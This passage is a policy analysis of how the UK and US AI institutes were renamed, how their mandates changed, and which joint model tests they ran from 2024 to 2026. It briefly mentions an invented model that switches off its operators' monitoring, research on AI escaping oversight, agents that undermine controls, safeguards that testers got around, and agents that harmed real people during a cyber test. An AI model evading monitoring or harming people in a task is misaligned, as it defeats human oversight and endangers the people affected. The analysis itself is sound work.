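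Kelly had described three pillars of the institute's work: testing, safety and security protocols, and guidance on AI-generated content. The June list omits the third, as well as the earlier task of mitigating algorithmic discrimination. Lutnick did not explicitly rule out either subject, whereas Kyle had explicitly ruled out bias.

The department announced no budget for the new mandate. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* later argued that the government had too little capacity to deal with extreme threats from advanced AI. It proposed an expanded center that would cost at least $155 million to set up and between $67 million and $155 million a year to run.

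### What the AI Action Plan added

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended giving the US institute a role in many more projects (unofficial copy in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). These were "recommended policy actions", so the plan did not guarantee the institute the staff or money to carry them out.

Several of the institute's tasks concerned foreign AI. It was to study whether advanced Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points or censored their answers, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". It would also help the intelligence agencies and others gather and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects that might affect national security.

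The administration wanted the institute to help other federal agencies run their own evaluations. It would contribute to guidelines for them and hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods. The institute would also help American developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders, and contribute to security standards for the data centers that handle the government's most sensitive work.

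The plan also included research that Lutnick had not mentioned. The administration wanted the institute to work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funding agency, on interpretability and control. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its answers. According to the plan, developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to rely on in defense, where lives are at stake.

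The plan also covered the danger that AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Institute for Law & AI argued that guarding against these risks should be a bipartisan priority.

### The two mandates compared

The table compares the UK institute's mandate after February 2025 with the US institute's after the Action Plan. "Dropped" includes earlier tasks that a government left out of its new mandate without explicitly forbidding them.

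| Subject | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological risks | Kept | Kept |
| Voluntary testing with developers | Kept | Kept |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Dropped |
| Guidance on AI-generated content | No comparable task, though it planned to study the effects on society | Dropped |
| Loss of human control | Kept | No explicit task, but research on AI control added |
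| Crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse | Added, with a dedicated team | No comparable task |
| Foreign AI systems | Kept, with a new instruction to test models from any country | Added, with a focus on adversaries |
| Political content of models' answers | Excluded | Added for Chinese models |
| International standards | Kept its work on shared protocols | Added the aim of US dominance |
| Other countries' AI regulation | No comparable task | Added the aim of resisting it |

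The institutes' mandates overlapped most on cyber-attacks and on chemical and biological weapons. A common method would also be most useful there, because both institutes still had to evaluate the same companies' models for the same dangers. Matching methods (*m* in the earlier example) should therefore have kept most of its value, and continuing had little political cost (*c*). Both governments dropped bias as a subject, which was much more contested. The theory of self-enforcing coordination predicts this pattern, but each government also had its own reasons to worry about cyber-attacks and weapons, and might have kept those tests even if the other institute had not existed.

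It is less clear how far the two governments' interests overlapped on loss of control. The UK institute was studying whether AI systems could escape human oversight, while the US plan supported research on control mainly to make AI dependable enough for defense. The two could still share some techniques, but a common test of whether a model can copy itself would be less useful to the UK if the US had no task that required it.

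Kyle told the UK institute to stay out of issues of political speech, whereas the Trump administration asked the US institute to examine the political content that Chinese models produce or omit. If the two institutes tested a Chinese model together, they could easily agree to look for security flaws, but the UK institute would probably have to leave questions about censorship to the US institute.

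The US goal of dominating international standards is the clearest sign of a possible distributional conflict, because it shows that the US wants its own standards to prevail. The UK institute also hoped to persuade developers and other governments to adopt protocols based on its research. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* argued that the US institute now seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration, which put the future of the Network in doubt. Lutnick's statement supports the worry about standards but does not rule out joint tests, and a country that wants others to adopt its methods has a reason to keep working with them.

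The UK institute's published priorities put more emphasis on cooperation than the US institute's did. The UK institute's research agenda named the US government among the main partners with which it shared findings, and said that it also worked with the Network. Lutnick's statement mentions neither the UK nor the Network, and the only international task it gives the US institute is to represent American interests.

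## Why did governments drop the word "safety", and who objected?

Peter Kyle argued that "security" was a more accurate name for what the UK institute already did. Howard Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation when he renamed the US institute, but didn't explain what was wrong with the word "safety". British critics feared that research on bias would suffer, and a critic at Harvard thought the new American name put speed ahead of caution. The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The following autumn the US institute took a third name, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

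### What the words cover

Three invented examples show why the choice of word matters. One AI model unfairly marks down women when ranking job applicants. Another helps a hacker break into a hospital's network. A third switches off the software its operators use to monitor it.

| | "Safety" (UK, 2023) | "Security" (UK, 2023) | "Security" (UK, 2025) | US institute's tasks (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
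| Biased hiring model | Covered | Not covered | Excluded | Not listed |
| Model that helps a hacker | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Model that evades its operators | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not listed |

All three are safety problems by the founding paper's definitions. None is a security problem in that paper's narrow sense, because nobody is attacking the AI systems themselves. Kyle's broader sense of "security" covers the second and third models but not the first.

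"Standards" describes something an institute produces, so it doesn't indicate which dangers the institute works on. A technical standard could deal with bias in hiring software or with cyber-attacks. In the US Department of Commerce's announcement, Lutnick used the word in at least three senses. He promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards", meaning the censorship and regulations he had just criticised. He also wanted AI to remain secure to "our national security standards", apparently a required level of protection. The standards he wanted industry to write, and the US to dominate abroad, were technical documents.

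The US institute did later address AI agents that undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. In October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in writing ten voluntary practices on the problem for AI developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Kyle's case for "security"

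Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit". In his Munich speech, he had also claimed that it matched what most people would expect of such an institute, though he cited no survey. His better argument was that the institute's staff were scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be", so it was not their job to decide what counted as bias.

Kyle also tied security to economic growth. He said that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it, and that the institute's tests would not stop anyone from selling a product.

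A spokesperson for his department went further, telling UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". The documents only partly support this.

By 2024 the institute, abbreviated AISI under both its names, was concentrating on subjects other than bias. Its *Fourth progress report*, published that May, announced test results on cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it published that October, listed its priorities as misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Under societal impacts, it mentioned whether AI could manipulate people's beliefs and whether AI gave safe advice, but not bias.

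But the institute had started with a broader purpose. PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'* quotes a joint statement from the launch in November 2023, in which the Prime Minister's office and the department named "social harms like bias and misinformation" among the risks the institute would explore. The institute's career-advice test had also looked for bias. The spokesperson was wrong to say "never", but could fairly have said that bias was not a stated priority by late 2024.

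"Security" doesn't exactly describe the work of the UK's AI Security Institute either, since its 2025 research agenda included people's overreliance on AI and AI's effects on jobs. On its government web page, the institute uses neither "safety" nor "security" to describe its mission, which is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

### Lutnick's case against the old approach

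Lutnick's statement is a poor explanation for dropping the word "safety", because he did not mention the word when he described the problem. He complained of censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", but then made national security the main focus of the institute's evaluations. He gave no example of the institute censoring anyone, and the institute had no power to regulate.

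A week earlier, he had sounded comfortable with the idea of safety. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that at an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025, he said people would want somewhere to go and ask, "Is this a safe model?" He added that the government would not regulate AI.

The Trump administration may have planned to keep the word. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two unnamed sources for that plan. One had seen an early draft of a press release that gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Lutnick announced a different name five days later. If Axios was right, the administration was willing to consider a name with "safety" in it, and the political cost of keeping the word (*c* in the earlier example) may have been fairly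 small. Even a small *c* could have been enough reason to drop it, because two institutes gain so little from having matching names.

Some supporters of the institute were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support for monitoring AI while keeping the US in the lead.

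Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a much larger change. He argued that "language is never neutral" in AI governance. He wrote that the old name stood for reducing long-term risks and being accountable to the public, while the new one put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

The mandate supports Carvao's view that priorities had changed, since Lutnick added the aim of dominating international standards and left out discrimination. "Above all" is harder to justify, because the institute kept its evaluations of cyber-attacks and weapons, and the AI Action Plan soon gave it a role in research on AI control. MacKenzie's "core mission" is accurate if it means testing models for these dangers, but it omits the new aims.

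### The objections in the UK

In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed UK institute's scope. He feared that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute would now go unaddressed. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI.

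The department told its critics that it remained committed to tackling bias by supporting regulators and "market innovation". In his letter to Parliament, Kyle named two programmes that dealt with bias. This partly answers Birtwistle, who had wondered whether the government still had a plan. A regulator may also be better placed than a team of AI testers to investigate one employer's hiring software.

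But many products can rely on the same underlying model. A single test of that model could find a bias that regulators would otherwise have to look for in each product. Neither Kyle nor his department named anyone who would do that testing, so Birtwistle's concern about a gap was reasonable.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued that security and transparency reinforce each other, and that if the government ignored the data used to train AI, the most powerful internet platforms would make the decisions. This was a reasonable criticism of government policy, but the renaming probably made little difference to the problem he raised, because the institute tested models that companies gave it voluntarily and had no power over what went into them.

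Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was worried about military use of AI. The UK institute was going to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, while major AI companies were bringing their models into national security work. She warned that attackers could exploit weaknesses in these models or extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She also wanted evaluations kept separate from industry partnerships.

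She had some grounds for concern about independence. The UK government announced the new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic to find uses for AI in public services and economic growth. The release included a statement from Anthropic's chief executive, who promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations. But a different government team had made the agreement, and Kyle was willing to criticize AI companies. He said in Munich that people could get around the safeguards of every model the institute had tested.

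The Independent also noted that in the same week the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Kyle changed his institute's name almost four months before Lutnick did, which makes the joint refusal weaker evidence that Kyle was trying to please Washington. Lutnick also did not copy the word "security". There is no sign that either government tried to get the other to adopt its label, as one should have if they had been fighting over a common one.

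### The Network's new name

The Network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They confirmed that the group would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. The government attributed the change to the group's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why the new name omits "safety". The trade publication MLex noted the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

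The UK became the Network's coordinator, tasked with helping to shape rigorous methods for measuring AI. All ten founding members, including the US, remained.

In its announcement, the UK did not ask members to rename their own institutes. The old name had suited members such as Japan, Canada and Singapore, but it had become awkward for the UK and the US. The timing suggests that the members wanted a name all of them could use, but the government did not give that as a reason.

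The new name used neither the UK's "security" nor the US's "standards", which is weak evidence against the idea that the more powerful side imposes its label. "Measurement" may still have appealed to the Americans, because it is NIST's main business.

### A third name for the US institute

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". A week later he directed the federal government to make the change in an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that agencies had to use the new term, or "SI", in their websites, reports and official communications, but did not have to revise existing regulations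 or contracts.

The US institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST was using that name by 16 October, when it published practices for dealing with agents that undermine controls, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) used it on 8 November. Lutnick's department announced its reasons for the 2025 change, but NIST doesn't seem to have issued a separate announcement explaining this one.

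The institute's tasks hardly changed. NIST's web page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Older items on the page still use "AI" and the institute's previous name.

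Trump's order gave "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a still-hypothetical system that is better than people at every intellectual task. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that the two meanings could cause confusion.

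The new term has already caused some confusion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme after it in November 2026. But Samuel Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, reserved "super intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways. He classed spam filters and chess engines as ordinary AI, though an agency following Trump's definition could call either of them super intelligence.

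The UK and US institutes can still understand each other despite the new vocabulary, as long as "SI" and "AI" have the same legal definition. The definitions might not match for long, because Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new federal one, which could be broader than the old one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* points out that American terms might then diverge from those in international standards and state laws. The Network's name, which contains "AI", was less than ten months old when Trump told his officials to stop using the term.

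The argument over security and safety continued after the order. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was increasingly presenting decisions about model safety as matters of national security. He objected that this approach called for secrecy, left the decisions to the executive's discretion, and overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His complaint resembles Birtwistle's, although Toh was responding to the appointment of intelligence and defence officials to lead Trump's new Super Intelligence Force.

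### Names for politicians, terms for testers

If an institute's name matters mainly to politicians and its technical terms matter mainly to testers, politicians should be able to change the name without affecting the terms.

NASA is a good example because it had to carry out Trump's order in detail. NASA staff cannot even write "previously known as AI", according to UA.News' *NASA replaces AI with superintelligence under Trump order* (2026). They may still use "machine learning", "large language models" and "chatbot", which distinguish one kind of system from another. An engineer would find it hard to work without these terms.

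The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes continued without interruption. The Marine Corps told its personnel that rules on security, privacy and responsible use stayed the same.

Changing a name can still disrupt technical work. NASA planned to change the web address of an AI platform called Ask Sage, and Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) reports that an internal document called this "a breaking change", likely to disrupt other software that connects to it. Even if people know that both names mean the same thing, someone may need to update the address in that software.

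Politicians don't always leave technical terms alone either. In March 2025, NIST reportedly dropped terms including "AI fairness" and "AI safety", both names of research fields, from its instructions to outside scientists. A technical term is therefore less likely to be dropped when it has no political associations, and "safety" had acquired some by then.

Voters may not have disliked the word. Tom's Hardware cites a 2026 poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. The poll came a year after the US institute's first renaming, and opinion may have changed by then. But if the public felt similarly in 2025, political opposition to the word "safety" came mainly from within the government and its allies.

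### Is "measurement" neutral?

The word "measurement" avoids some of the dispute, because governments that disagree about which dangers matter most can still agree on how to test whether a model can write malicious code. That makes it useful for a group of ten members with different politics.

The UK institute's career-advice test produced figures, just as a cyber test does. The institute could measure how differently a model advised richer and poorer teenagers without deciding how fair the model ought to be, which weakens Kyle's argument that bias is a matter for politicians. But he was right that a political judgement was involved, because choosing to run the test meant treating unequal advice as a possible harm.

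The Network's members described their goal as measuring the "capabilities" of advanced AI, which could narrow their choices further. A capability test would show whether a model could help a hacker. To detect bias in the hiring model, they would need to test its behaviour by comparing how it treats different applicants. A capability test of the third model would show whether it could switch off its operators' monitoring, but not whether it would try.

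Testers also have to decide which parts of a model's behaviour to examine. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests checked only whether an agent had booked the correct flight. An agent could pass such a test despite making a serious mistake along the way, and testers would find the mistake only if they examined every step.

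## Did the two institutes go on testing AI models together?

Yes, but they published fewer joint results after 2024. The UK and US institutes released results from three joint exercises within about a month in late 2024, before either changed its name. In 2025 both helped OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in their safeguards, and in July 2026 they tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But the US did not take part in a Network exercise in February 2025. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US had reviewed them, a request it reportedly dropped within three weeks.

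### The Network's first exercise

In October and November 2024, experts from the UK, the US and Singapore met weekly to test Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to learn how to run a joint test, so they used public benchmarks (standard sets of questions), even though these were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes what went wrong and how the testers fixed it.

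The first benchmark consisted of school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. They shared their code and the model's answers to find out why. Their software had extracted the final answers in different ways, and they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%.

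The second benchmark tested reading comprehension and included unanswerable questions to see whether the model would make up answers. This time the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two kept theirs basic. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the US test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. Someone who saw only the British and American scores could easily have thought they came from different models.

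The US institute ran the third benchmark alone, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less written material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The Network's members concluded that native speakers could help them design fairer tests.

These results support the earlier assumption that institutes gain more from matching their methods than their names. The exercise also appears to fulfil the promise in the April 2024 memorandum of at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

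### Two tests before release

The UK and US institutes also tested two models before their public release. They published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. In each case, they had access for a limited period and gave the developer their findings before it released the model.

The institutes called these tests joint, but each ran its own tasks. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) describes "separate but complementary tests". MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), and described the testing as "parallel". "Parallel" is a fair description of the tasks, but the institutes did coordinate by covering the same subjects, comparing each new model with the same older ones,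 and publishing a single report.

The table gives the main scores. "Best older model" means the highest score among the models the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
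| Improving other AI models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the American test of improving other AI models, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the most that humans had achieved.

The two institutes' cybersecurity tests gave opposite results for both models. Claude did slightly worse than the best older model in the American test and better in the British one. For o1, the US institute found a clear improvement and the UK institute found a decline. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and Claude's shortfall in the American test was only one challenge out of 40. But o1's improvement and decline were each 10 percentage points. The results don't contradict each other, because the institutes used different challenges and the UK figures cover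 only one level of difficulty, but they show how hard it is to combine findings from different tests.

Scores for the same models also changed from one month to the next. The four models compared with o1 had all been in the Claude test, including the upgraded Claude itself. The highest score among these four on the UK's apprentice-level challenges rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, while the highest on the American test of improving AI models fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes didn't explain these changes in their summaries, but different tasks, prompts or tools could account for them.

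The o1 test shows why such choices matter. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), the version they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. Both institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, a practice called capability elicitation. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

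Both tests covered biology, but only the US institute published its biology results. The UK institute chose not to, so the two governments already had different policies on publication while they were working closely together. In the US tests, Claude and o1 answered questions on research tasks about as well as the older models. Claude usually did much worse than human experts, but it sometimes beat them when the US institute gave it specialist biology software.

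The Claude test also covered safeguards, and both institutes found that people could get around the versions they tested. They noted that judgments about whether a request is harmful are often subjective, and that developers' acceptable use rules differ between countries, including the UK and the US.

### The Network's later exercises

The Network's second exercise followed up the problem with languages by examining how well AI models kept to safety rules in different languages. Members discussed it in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

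The Network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the Australian government's page on the exercise, lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants alongside the three leaders. The page uses the Network's later name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US was the only one of the ten founding members not listed, although its institute had run the language benchmark in the first exercise.

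The renamings can't explain the US institute's absence, because both came after the Paris meeting. A more likely cause is the change of government in Washington, which had left the institute waiting for a new mandate. But the Network may have planned the exercise before Trump took office, and the institute may have declined for another reason, such as a shortage of staff.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK institute's dated list of its publications. The entry doesn't name the participants, so it doesn't show whether the US had returned.

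The Network's exercises continued while American participation became less certain. That uncertainty was a setback for cooperation among the ten members, but it is weak evidence about the partnership between the UK and the US, because the two institutes were still working together outside the Network that year.

### Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how both institutes had helped them find and fix security weaknesses. This was the first public account of substantial cooperation since the US institute was renamed three months earlier.

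The American account leaves little doubt that the institutes had cooperated. CAISI (2025) reported on 25 September that it had completed its research and evaluations "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", and credited this work with concrete security improvements at both companies. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that government researchers found a range of previously unknown weaknesses and methods of attack.

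It is harder to tell whether the institutes carried out the tests together. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that "each organization" evaluated several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The institutes worked under separate agreements with Anthropic, which suggests at least some parallel testing. They tested the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released them, so some pre-deployment testing by both institutes continued after the change of government.

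OpenAI published its account of the work on 12 September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). It described the two institutes together as research and standards bodies committed to the secure use of AI.

The two institutes gave different reasons for the work. CAISI said it was part of its task of protecting American companies from threats such as hackers. A day after OpenAI's post, UK AISI said the work was meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. These aims are compatible, and neither institute had to adopt the other's reasons to do the work.

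The public learned less in 2025 than it had in 2024. CAISI's announcement gave no scores and referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details, so outsiders depended mainly on the companies to describe problems with their own products. Caution is reasonable, since a detailed account of a weakness could help somebody exploit it, but in 2024 the institutes had published a general finding about Claude's safeguards without explaining how to defeat them.

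### The joint test of a Chinese model

The clearest evidence that joint testing continued is an assessment of the model Kimi K3, which the two institutes published on 23 July 2026, more than a year after the second renaming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model one week earlier and planned to make its weights available for anyone to download by 27 July, after which the company could no longer withdraw them.

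The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. Carnegie Mellon University developed the first, ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks as of June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code they choose. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

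The second test simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the average number of steps each model reached.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

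The institutes called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

Judging by the published account, the Kimi K3 assessment was more fully joint than the 2024 tests. The 2024 reports credited nearly every finding to one institute or the other, while the Kimi K3 assessment credits its findings to both. It does not say how the institutes divided the work, so one may have done most of it, but both took responsibility for the same scores.

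The timing also makes the test useful evidence. Kimi K3 did not exist under Biden, so the institutes can't have been finishing work begun then. They also published within a week of its release, which would have been difficult without an existing working relationship.

Each institute could test Chinese models on its own. CAISI had evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. In July 2026 the UK institute published its own comparison of open and closed models. It found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months before them. The institutes could therefore have published separately on Kimi K3, but they chose to work together.

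Kimi K3 was an easy subject for the institutes to agree on. Both mandates covered cyber-attacks and foreign models, and the assessment avoided the political content of the model's answers, which Kyle had told the UK institute to leave alone. The model was already public, so the institutes did not need to share a British or American company's secrets. The comparison with American models was more sensitive because the institutes tested those models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do.

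In its list, which runs to 26 October, UK AISI describes no other 2026 test as joint with CAISI. It published its own findings that year on several leading American models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 2024, the two institutes had published their findings on new American models together.

### Agreements and access to models

In September 2025, the UK and US governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a new political commitment to cooperate on several technologies. It included a passage on the partnership between the two institutes. That December, the press reported that the US had suspended the deal. The institutes published the Kimi K3 assessment seven months later, so the reported suspension did not end their joint testing.

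In a September 2025 statement, CAISI said the two institutes would work towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and in standards for AI models, and try to understand the most advanced models better. CAISI did not promise any joint tests.

Agreements with developers matter more for pre-deployment testing. Microsoft made agreements with both institutes in May 2026. Its collaboration with the UK institute covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can cope with advanced AI. The US institute later removed the announcement of its own agreements. Such pairs of agreements make a joint test possible but don't require one, and the institutes could instead test the same model separately.

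In May 2026 the UK institute also agreed to share research findings with the Australian AI Safety Institute, and a month later the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on making advanced AI safe and secure. These agreements could not replace access to the leading American developers' models, because neither Australia nor Germany is home to those developers.

That access came into doubt in September 2026. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US had reviewed them. The aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners got access to them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

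Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK institute. In a letter published that month, the institute said the company had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. British officials played down the wider request and said they were still working closely with the US government.

The White House seems to have reversed the request quickly. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that month that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this access would continue but said the UK had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test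 latest AI models, minister says*).

The episode shows that joint testing is more than a simple coordination problem. Even the best common method is useless to the UK if it can't get the model, and the US government can influence whether it does. The request broke no published promise about methods, but it could still have ended joint pre-deployment testing without either institute choosing to stop.

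### The count by year

The table lists the joint tests and exercises described above. It includes the 2025 safeguards work, although the institutes may have done much of that work in parallel.

| Published | What the institutes tested | Who took part | Subject | What was published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | UK, US and Singapore, with advice from other Network members | Maths, reading and languages | Scores and lessons about methods |
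| 19 November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK and US | Biology, cyber, software and safeguards | Joint report with scores |
| 18 December 2024 | o1 | UK and US | Biology, cyber and software | Joint report with scores |
| February 2025 | AI models in several languages | Nine Network members, without the US | Whether models follow safety rules | Report on methods |
| July 2025 | AI agents | Network members, with US participation unconfirmed | Data leaks, fraud and cyber | Article on methods |
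| September 2025 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems | UK and US | Safeguards and security | Companies' accounts and short official statements |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK and US | Cyber | Joint assessment with scores |

The UK and US both took part in three joint tests in 2024, at least one in 2025, and one in 2026 up to 26 October. They published scores together for all three tests in 2024 and the one in 2026, but for none in 2025.

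The count shows that the renamings did not end joint testing. It can't establish a steady decline, because the numbers are tiny and all three results from 2024 came out within about a month. Nobody knows whether the institutes would have kept up that pace under their old names.

Some joint work may also be missing. The UK institute's list omits the Network's first two exercises, although the institute helped lead both. The institutes could also have tested other models together in private, which Kyle's plan to share results only with allies would allow.

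The UK institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in the late summer of 2026 after AI agents took action against real people during a test, an incident it reported in August. It was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A lack of joint cyber tests during the pause is therefore poor evidence of a dispute with the US.

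The UK and US institutes' joint tests have changed more clearly in kind than in number. The institutes have not published a joint report on an unreleased American model since December 2024, and the only model they have scored together since then was Chinese and already publicly available.

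## Did their testing methods and technical terms stay aligned?

In 2026 the UK and US institutes agreed on general rules for testing AI models and shared some software and definitions, but did not adopt the same tests or vocabulary. The US institute published a draft guide in January, and the Network built on it in its first best practice document that July. The US institute estimated that Chinese models trailed the leading ones by about eight months, and the UK institute estimated four to seven months, but they measured different things.

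### From an American draft to a common document

On 30 January 2026, CAISI, the US institute, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark tests that software grades automatically. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and draw on CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. CAISI did not mention the UK or the Network in its announcement.

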